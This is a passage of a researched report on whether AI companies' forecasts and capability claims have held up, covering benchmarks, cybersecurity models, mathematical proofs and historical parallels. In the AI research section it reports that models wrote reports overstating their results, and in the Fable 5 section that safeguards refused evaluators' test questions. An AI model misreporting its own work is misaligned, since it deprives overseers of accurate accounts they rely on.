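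If commercial interest were the main cause of these errors, forecasters without such an interest should have done much better. Some of the most careful work comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then surpasses people at everything within about a year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened.

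The group divided the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed for each of its numerical forecasts, and found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A simple average of the forecasts gives 75 percent, but the group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 forecasts were about computing power. Its worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It expected the best score to rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5 percent, so the gain was less than a fifth of what the group predicted. It did better on OpenAI's annual revenue, predicting $18 billion when it was about $20 billion.

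These authors sell no AI, and most of them worry about it, yet on the whole they predicted faster progress than occurred. Their error was smaller than Amodei's. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, progress takes about one and a half times as long as expected. Amodei's forecast, if its midpoint was four and a half months, took three to four times as long as expected to come true at his own company.

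Respondents to a separate forecasting survey expected AI models to score 88 percent on the SWE-bench Verified test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, expecting about half the actual amount.

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, have greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had predicted 13 years for something that took three, so they were proportionally about as wrong as Amodei was about code, but in the opposite direction.

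That is only one question, and superforecasters may do better on others, but it shows how much accuracy a listener can lose by replacing a forecaster who has a stake in the outcome with one who doesn't. A government that planned around the superforecasters' date would have been ten years late, compared with about a year early if it had used Amodei's.

Surveys of AI researchers are harder to grade because they mostly concern distant dates. In 2022, researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date had moved to 2047. A panel of experts since surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects the share of US work hours that involve AI to rise from 2 percent to 18 percent by 2030, a forecast that is still pending.

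### When skeptics were wrong

Skeptics have made fewer dated forecasts, and some have been right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, predicted in 2025 that no single AI system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged him correct.

Taylor's own skeptical forecast was wrong. In 2023, Taylor posed a puzzle that language models could not solve: write a string of 20 words in which a word appears twice in a row exactly twice, and three times in a row exactly twice. Taylor thought models might solve it by 2025, but expected them still to fail at some similar task that people find easy. Models improved faster than Taylor expected, mainly because companies trained them to reason step by step before answering.

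Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. LeCun's employer was investing heavily in AI, but his claim was pessimistic, so an official who discounted only optimistic claims from interested parties would have had no reason to discount it.

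Other skeptical forecasts are still unresolved. One writer in Taylor's collection predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Anthropic's staff already report large gains, but people often overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

### Which forecasts get counted

Taylor graded 12 forecasts about 2025. Ten were wrong, some narrowly, and nine of those ten overestimated AI progress. These proportions are not a reliable guide to AI forecasts in general. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect striking progress.

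Attention to the earliest forecasts makes this worse, because the earliest of many guesses is usually too early, just as the lowest bid on a government contract is usually too low. If newspapers report only the five earliest of 100 guesses about when AI will reach some goal, readers will see five failed forecasts even if the guesses are right on average.

A skeptic's forecast that AI will not do something before 2035 can be proved wrong next year, but it can't be proved right until 2035. An optimist's forecast that AI will do it by 2035 can be proved right early but not wrong. A list of skeptics' failures to date therefore proves little about skeptics in general unless it includes only forecasts whose dates have passed.

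Vague wording makes many forecasts impossible to grade. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. It was not doing so at Anthropic by then, but because he said "may", his forecast was not strictly wrong. Whether Altman's forecast of AGI comes true depends on what he will accept as AGI. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could "imminently" see what it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The warning had no date and was based on models the company had yet to build. Anthropic's safety policy does define the acceleration, so someone could check whether it happened.

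Redwood's proposed remedy would be easy for the companies to adopt. They would forecast what AI will do in the next three to 12 months, with clear rules for deciding whether each forecast came true. Redwood also recommends praising executives who make such forecasts, because they may otherwise learn from Amodei's experience to say nothing specific.

### Late or never

Claude came to write 90 percent of Anthropic's code, but the full FCS brigade never arrived. In March 2025 an outsider could not have been sure whether Amodei's forecast would ever come true, but evidence came in quickly. Claude's share of merged code rose from almost nothing to about half in eight months. The first FCS battalion, by comparison, got no closer in more than four years. Officials who are unsure whether a forecast is late or hopeless can ask for the same measurement every few months and see whether it is getting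 closer to the forecast.

Readers can also try to correct a forecast's date, as the Army's cost estimates could have been corrected. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years. If progress runs at 65 percent of the expected pace, as it did for the AI Futures Project, the date becomes roughly the start of 2028. Amodei's coding forecast was a year late, and adding a year to Anthropic's date gives almost the same answer. But if powerful AI takes three to four times as long as the company expects, it will arrive between 2030 and 2033. With only one completed forecast, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's delays are a fixed length or grow when the goal is further away.

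How much a delay matters depends on what the listener did in response to the forecast. When FCS ended, the Army had spent billions on equipment that mostly did not exist, but a government department that began retraining its programmers in 2025 because of Amodei's forecast would have started only about a year too early.

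## Have AI companies' claims about existing models held up?

Outsiders can test claims about existing models without waiting for a predicted date to arrive, and they have tested many. Nobody has kept a full count, and the claims that make news are not typical, so the well-known cases cannot show how often AI companies are right. They do show which kinds of claims tend to hold up when tested.

### Mathematical discoveries

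In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. (Weil had been OpenAI's chief product officer when the Army Reserve commissioned him that summer.) Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website tracking the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. His site lists a problem as open if he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search that found published solutions Bloom had missed, but it had not solved the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

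A year later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method is likely to beat the standard approximations even slightly. This time the company also supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying the proof introduces a completely new construction.

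OpenAI had at least as much reason to boast in 2026 as in 2025, so readers could not use its motive to tell the true announcement from the false one. The same was true of General Dynamics' motive in the cases of the Stryker and FCS.

A human still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the company named, because a small slip in a definition can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. A human also has to check that the result is new, which is where the Erdős claim went wrong. But readers can make both checks without trusting the company or using its model. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, with a system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. Outsiders could not try the model, but they could run the proof through Lean, and experts have since read and understood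 it.

### Benchmark scores

When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick second on the site. In small print, Meta disclosed that it had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena ranked it. LMArena said Meta's reading of the site's policy did not match what it expects from companies, and it published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so readers could see which answers voters had preferred.

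Meta also privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating was typically off by ten points in either direction, the highest rating would exceed the true one by about 20 points by chance. Meta denied training its models on test answers. Yann LeCun, after leaving the company, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit."

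OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a math benchmark that an official might have trusted more because an outside evaluator ran it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, published the benchmark in November 2024 and kept most of its problems secret so that models could not memorize the answers. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2 percent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only after that announcement. Their contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it sooner, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

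This conflict is harder to allow for than Meta's, because a reader who distrusted every test OpenAI ran itself would still have trusted this one. Walton thought this hidden kind of bias was the worst. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open.

The conflict of interest did not show whether the score was wrong. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10 percent. Several differences could explain the gap, which some people took as proof of cheating. The public version was a different model, OpenAI had probably let its own version compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems. A better test was to use problems that Epoch had held back from OpenAI, since a model trained on the problems OpenAI had seen should do worse on the others. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten of the 20 held-back problems in the hardest tier and five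 of the 28 that OpenAI had. These samples are small, but the results suggest that there was no cheating.

The best score on that tier was about 5 percent when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. The capability that OpenAI advertised in 2024 was real and grew quickly. People were still right to ask who had paid for the test, because asking led them to the held-back problems, which could settle whether OpenAI's claim was true.

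### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that it withheld from the public as too dangerous, on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's makers) in critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers got a similar tool. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model without a commercial release.

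Sam Altman of OpenAI soon accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he is an interested party too. Other critics suspected that the model was not ready to sell and that Anthropic was building excitement before its share offering.

At least one of Anthropic's headline figures for its Mythos model was misleading. In one test, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the company's previous model. But the test used a copy of Firefox without some of its defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. With those two flaws removed, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4 percent of the time. Anthropic also published the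 lower figure, so a careful reader could avoid being misled.

Besides the claim about danger, Anthropic had said that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them. Outsiders reached a different verdict on each of these three claims.

### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most informative early test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of the test's two kinds of task was the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

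The other kind of task was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI called "The Last Ones." It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower," which involves industrial equipment. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos then finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in three of ten.

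These results support the claim about exploiting flaws but only partly support the claim about danger, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighed all the public evidence. Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits flaws. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch said some people had seen no difference between the two models because several early comparisons used an unfinished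 version of Mythos, and because both models scored close to the maximum on some of the tests.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But these organizations had also started spending much more on finding flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warned that counts of published vulnerabilities are not a reliable measure of security, and reported that Mozilla had begun publishing flaws separately that it used to group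 together, which raises the count.

Anthropic's partners praised the model. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that the model helped Mozilla find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mozilla considered it as good as an elite security researcher. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models of this kind, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Partners who received free use of a scarce model had some reason to speak well of it. But Mozilla had to fix each flaw and ship the fix to its users, which it would be unlikely to do if the flaws weren't real.

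### What the maintainers of curl found

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, had less reason to be polite. Phones, cars, televisions and servers use curl, a free program for transferring data. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it, so somebody who had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report.

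The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were documented behavior, and the fifth was a bug that didn't affect security. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was meaningfully better than earlier AI tools, which had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months.

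Supporters of Mythos replied that curl was an unusually hard case because so many people and programs had already searched it, and Epoch made a similar point. But the next version of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credited this to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 more, including a rare one of high severity. So curl still had many flaws when Mythos scanned it, and the scan missed most of them. That counts against a large jump in the ability to find flaws, though one scan of one program is a limited test, as Stenberg acknowledged.

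Stenberg described the hype as marketing, but the same post warned that projects that do not scan their code with AI leave flaws for attackers to find. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were better than ever. When critics of AI urged the project to ignore them, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replied that the reports were typically accurate and that ignoring real flaws would leave users exposed.

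In November, curl had a second chance to grade Anthropic, this time on a scanning service that the company offers to open-source projects. The service sent an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the project's verdicts:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
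| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, though the service had labeled most of these faults as more serious than they were. This was partly because the curl project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80 percent of this batch, compared with about 43 percent of the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

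Someone who gets a similar email about a similar program could reasonably expect about one in nine of the reported vulnerabilities to be real. Discarding the reports because Anthropic makes the scanner would leave 41 faults in place.

### Was Mythos too dangerous to release?

On June 9, two months after withholding Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. The timing fits both the company's account, that it gave defenders a head start while it built protections, and the critics' account, that it advertised a product it was not yet ready to sell. Judging the claim of danger therefore requires evidence of what the models can do.

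Fable 5's safeguards made it harder for outsiders to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their secret questions because Anthropic had begun to retain users' data. Safeguards against misuse can therefore prevent outsiders from checking the claim used to justify them.

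Epoch concluded that the abilities were not just hype and that if they became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Competitors have since reported similar abilities. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox and built 948 working attacks on Linux (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. In the spring, OpenAI's Altman had called very similar claims fear-based marketing.

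Anthropic was right that models could now attack weakly defended systems on their own, and saying so helped its marketing. It had less support for implying that Mythos was far better than other models at finding flaws.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In one week of December 2026, officials had to judge two easily confused announcements about cryptography. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers, written by an internal Claude model, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, so the new "post-quantum" standards that will replace much of today's encryption depend on them. One paper describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs.

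The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, a method that needs *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps is quasi-polynomial. When *n* is 1,024, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while an exponential method that doubles its work each time *n* rises by one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. That is an enormous improvement mathematically, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far beyond any computer, and large enough quantum computers do not exist yet.

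A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the papers and found that the attack does not break the US standards. It also expected the attack to improve, and advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the same advice. The American standards agency said it remained confident in its standards. The experts accepted the mathematics but took a narrower view of its practical significance. They could do this within days because Anthropic had published everything they needed.

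The other announcement gave outsiders much less information. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and it urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, described this as the NSA disagreeing with its own government. The two messages are compatible, since a network that holds military secrets must be protected against attacks that nobody else will face for years.

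On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance.

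The NSA employs many people who could verify a mathematical weakness once somebody had explained it. The British agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so its statement may add little to the American one. Whitehouse also referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, so Britain confirmed the weakness but not the role of AI in finding it. The companies consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that officials and the companies coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

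Even so, the evidence is much stronger than the companies' word alone. Two competitors reported the same kind of finding, and the government told operators of its most sensitive networks to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change they would have little reason to rush if the weaknesses were trivial. The public can be fairly confident that something is wrong with some cryptography now in use, but cannot judge how serious it is.

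### A new enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

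Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If that is right, the two groups may have found the same thing in the same public data.

Anthropic's announcement combined several claims, and the dispute is about the ones outsiders could not check. Any biologist can look up the DNA sequences to see whether the enzymes exist. Checking whether the enzymes were new would require knowing about other people's unpublished work, and only Anthropic has the records that would show how much the agents did without help.

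### How much research can AI do?

METR's measurements largely support AI companies' claims that their models can now do long pieces of technical work. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. That length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The tasks were mostly software tasks with answers a computer could check, which suit AI models better than vaguer work does.

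In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch tested something closer to invention by asking models to devise an AI training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Epoch paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores reflect memory as well as invention.

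Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August can be true even if Claude is bad at inventing training methods, because most research work consists of smaller jobs such as writing code and running experiments. The more serious problem with the estimate is that Anthropic's own models rated the work.

Modest errors in the ratings could greatly inflate Claude's share. Suppose the models recognize 90 percent of the tasks that Claude led but also credit Claude with 20 percent of the tasks that people led. A reading of 26 percent would then mean a true share of only about 9 percent. The February reading is some evidence against an error this large, because it was under 1 percent, and it could not have been that low if the models had been wrongly crediting Claude with 20 percent of people's tasks. For the August figure to be badly wrong, the models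 would have had to start crediting Claude more readily after February. That is possible, since Claude's accounts of its work may have become more persuasive, and Epoch found that models overstate what they have done.

Asking the staff instead would not solve the problem. In a 2025 experiment, METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on about half of 246 tasks from their own projects, chosen at random. They took 19 percent longer with AI but afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people's ability to judge how much time AI saves them may not have. Until the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited can examine a sample of the work, the 26 percent figure is best treated as a sign of rapid growth whose exact level is unknown.

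### OpenAI's lead over its competitors

According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior US officials from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. This was before the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous. DeepSeek then became the first company outside the United States to reproduce OpenAI's advance in step-by-step reasoning, which the newspaper described as a jarring moment for industry leaders and officials.

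The release dates suggest that OpenAI's estimate of "four to six months" was less wrong than the shock implied. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own on November 20 and the full R1 model on January 20, 2025. The gap between previews was a little over two months, but the gap between OpenAI's preview and R1 was a little over four, which makes the estimate just about right. However, DeepSeek's models also seemed much cheaper to build, and the estimate would not have prepared an official for that.

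OpenAI could have been honest and still misjudged its lead, because the size of a lead depends on what competitors are doing in private, and a company knows much more about its own models than about anyone else's. To better estimate DeepSeek's progress, officials needed a source with knowledge of that company's work.

### Which claims held?

| Claim | What outsiders could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|
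| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | The published literature | False |
| Llama 4 Maverick was second on LMArena | The version that Meta released | It came 32nd |
| An AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture | A proof in Lean | Correct |
| Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws | The model, for selected testers | Confirmed |
| A scanner found 45 vulnerabilities in curl | Every report | Five confirmed, 36 ordinary bugs |
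| AI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The details, for governments only | Valid, severity unknown to the public |
| Claude agents found a new enzyme system | The DNA sequences but not the search | Novelty disputed |
| Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research work | Only the company's summary | Unconfirmed |

The Erdős and Llama 4 claims were false even though they were among the easiest to check. False claims that were easy to check were refuted quickly. A better sign that a claim was true was that the company had given its proof, working model or details of a flaw to someone competent to find fault with them. Weil offered a count of solved problems instead, as Meta did with a score for a model that people could not download.

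Companies were usually right that a model had produced a real result. The proofs were valid, most of the reported bugs were genuine, and GPT-5 did find solutions. Companies were more often wrong, or their claims impossible to confirm, when they said the result was new, the model had worked alone, the flaw was serious, or nobody else could do the same. Each of these claims requires a comparison with something outside the model, and often outside the company's knowledge. An official can accept that a model found 45 faults and still ask somebody else how many are serious.

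## When has distrust of a seller hidden a real capability?

A government can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to check a true claim. In 1905, the US War Department turned away the Wright brothers, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, when they offered to sell it a working airplane.

### The Wright brothers and the War Department

The War Department had already paid for an airplane by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose unmanned models had flown as far as three-quarters of a mile. Its Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which investigated new weapons, set aside $50,000 for him in 1898. Langley's full-size machine fell into the water both times it was launched, in October and December 1903. Congress was unhappy about the money, and the Board refused to provide more, according to the Air Force Historical Studies Office's *The United States Army Air Arm. April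 1861 to April 1917* (1985). Nine days after the second failure, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

In January 1905, the Wright brothers wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, that they had made 105 flights the previous year, two of them five minutes long. They offered to sell machines to the government at a contract price, or to provide their knowledge and a license to their patents. *The Wright Brothers*, a sympathetic biography from Dayton History Books, reprints the correspondence. The Board's president replied that it could not give inventors financial assistance and that the Wrights' machine did not appear to be ready for practical use. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1905) called the reply a "flat turndown" and pointed out that the brothers had not asked for assistance.

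The Wrights tried again that October, four days after a flight of 24 miles. This time they wrote to the Secretary of War and offered a machine that the Army would accept only after trial flights, at a price that depended on how well it performed. The Board's new president sent back the same paragraph about financial assistance and asked for drawings. The Wrights repeated that they wanted no assistance and asked what their machine would have to do. On October 24, the Board decided not to set any requirements until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator, although the Wrights had flown such a machine nearly two years earlier.

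Distrust of inventors who wanted money explains much of this. The Board had received many requests for money and sent the Wrights its standard paragraph, which refused them something they had not asked for. The Air Force Historical Studies Office concludes that the members apparently did not believe the Wrights had flown, and probably also remembered Langley. Their disbelief was a reasonable guess about the typical letter from an inventor of flying machines. But in October the Wrights had offered to be paid only if the machine worked, and the Board treated that offer like all the others.

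An office accident contributed to the first refusal. Nevin had agreed to take the January letter to the Secretary of War himself, but he fell ill, and his staff sent it to the Board without a cover note, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* (2004). Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers, suspected something similar, and asked in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905) whether a mistaken statement had gone with the letter. The accident cannot explain the October refusal, since the second letter went directly to the Secretary. The first refusal was also less wrong than it looks, because the 1904 machine was still hard to control. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* calls its successor the first practical airplane, and the brothers got that machine working properly only in September 1905.

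The Wrights' secrecy caused much of the remaining delay. They had no patent until May 1906 and feared that anyone who studied the machine could copy it. As late as December 1905, Wright hoped to sell the invention as a strict secret. When spectators began to gather in the fall of 1905, the brothers stopped flying until May 1908. They would demonstrate the machine only to a buyer who had signed a contract, and no government would sign before seeing it.

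Britain's experience suggests how much the secrecy mattered, because British officers were interested from the start. Lieutenant Colonel John Capper visited Dayton in 1904, saw photographs of the machine in the air and encouraged the Wrights to make an offer. But the War Office wanted its attaché to watch a flight, and the Wrights would only let him talk to witnesses. Price was another obstacle, since they asked for £500 for each mile the machine flew in its best trial. A machine that met the British goal of 50 miles would have cost at least £25,000, far more than the interested officer could spend. In December 1906, Britain decided not to buy. A more trusting reply from Washington might not have led to a sale either, though the Board could easily have sent an officer to Dayton to question the witnesses. In 1906, a new president of the Board said he might send somebody, but he never did.

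By 1907, American officials had different objections, which they could hold even if they believed the Wrights could fly. Members of the Aero Club of America had brought the Wrights to the attention of President Theodore Roosevelt, and the Board asked the brothers for an offer. They wanted $100,000, which the Board did not have. Brigadier General James Allen, the Army's chief signal officer, also doubted that the airplane would be much use in war, because he thought its bombs would miss by at least half a mile.

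Wilbur broke the deadlock that December by meeting the Board and lowering the price to $25,000. The Signal Corps, Allen's branch of the Army, then published a specification under which the Army would pay nothing until a machine had passed its trials, including an hour in the air. The Army would pay the full price for a machine that flew at 40 miles per hour. It would add a tenth for each mile per hour above that, up to 44, subtract a tenth for each one below, and reject anything slower than 36. The *New York Globe* objected that nobody had ever built a machine like this.

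Three of the 41 proposals met the terms, and the Army gave contracts to all three bidders. J. F. Scott of Chicago asked for $1,000, Augustus Herring of New York for $20,000, and the Wrights for $25,000. Scott could not raise the money to build his machine, and Herring brought only an engine and the middle section of a biplane. The Army paid neither of them. Orville's first trials ended in September 1908, when a propeller cracked and the plane crashed, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army gave the brothers more time. About 7,000 people watched Orville's speed test on July 30, 1909, according to Bradsher (2019), in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*. He averaged about 42 miles per hour, and the Army paid $30,000.

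All three bidders wanted the Army's money, but only one could fly, and the contract let the Army find out which without judging anyone's honesty. The Wrights had proposed very similar terms in October 1905, but the Army did not sign until February 1908. It lost more than two years, during which the world's most experienced pilots did not fly at all.

### SpaceX's costs and dates

Independent cost analysts were right about FCS, but they were far too pessimistic about the cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. According to SpaceNews, NASA estimated in 2010 what the rocket should have cost to develop, using a model developed by SAIC, Boeing's partner on FCS. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) reports the results in 2010 dollars. *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* gives the company's own figure.

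| Estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| NASA, if it had developed the rocket in its usual way | $3,977 million |
| NASA, for a more commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| NASA, after visiting SpaceX, under a contract that repays costs and adds a fee | $1,383 million |
| NASA, after visiting SpaceX, under a fixed-price contract | $443 million |
| SpaceX's own figure | Just over $300 million |

The visit revealed errors in the information NASA had used. For example, NASA had counted the weight of some structures as electronics and had underestimated how much SpaceX had taken from its earlier rocket or bought off the shelf. But correcting these errors lowered the estimate only to $1,383 million. The much larger drop, to $443 million, came from assuming a fixed price, stable requirements, a lean organization and no government oversight. NASA also left out the contractor's fee, program support and a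 reserve for surprises. Without two test rockets, the $443 million estimate falls to $300 million, almost exactly what SpaceX said it had spent. But NASA already knew SpaceX's figure when it revised its assumptions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A base rate is useful only if the earlier projects resemble the new one. FCS had changing requirements and a contract that reimbursed the contractor's costs, like the weapons auditors compared it to. SpaceX worked differently from the builders of earlier rockets, and an official who relied on those builders' costs would have concluded SpaceX's claim was impossible.

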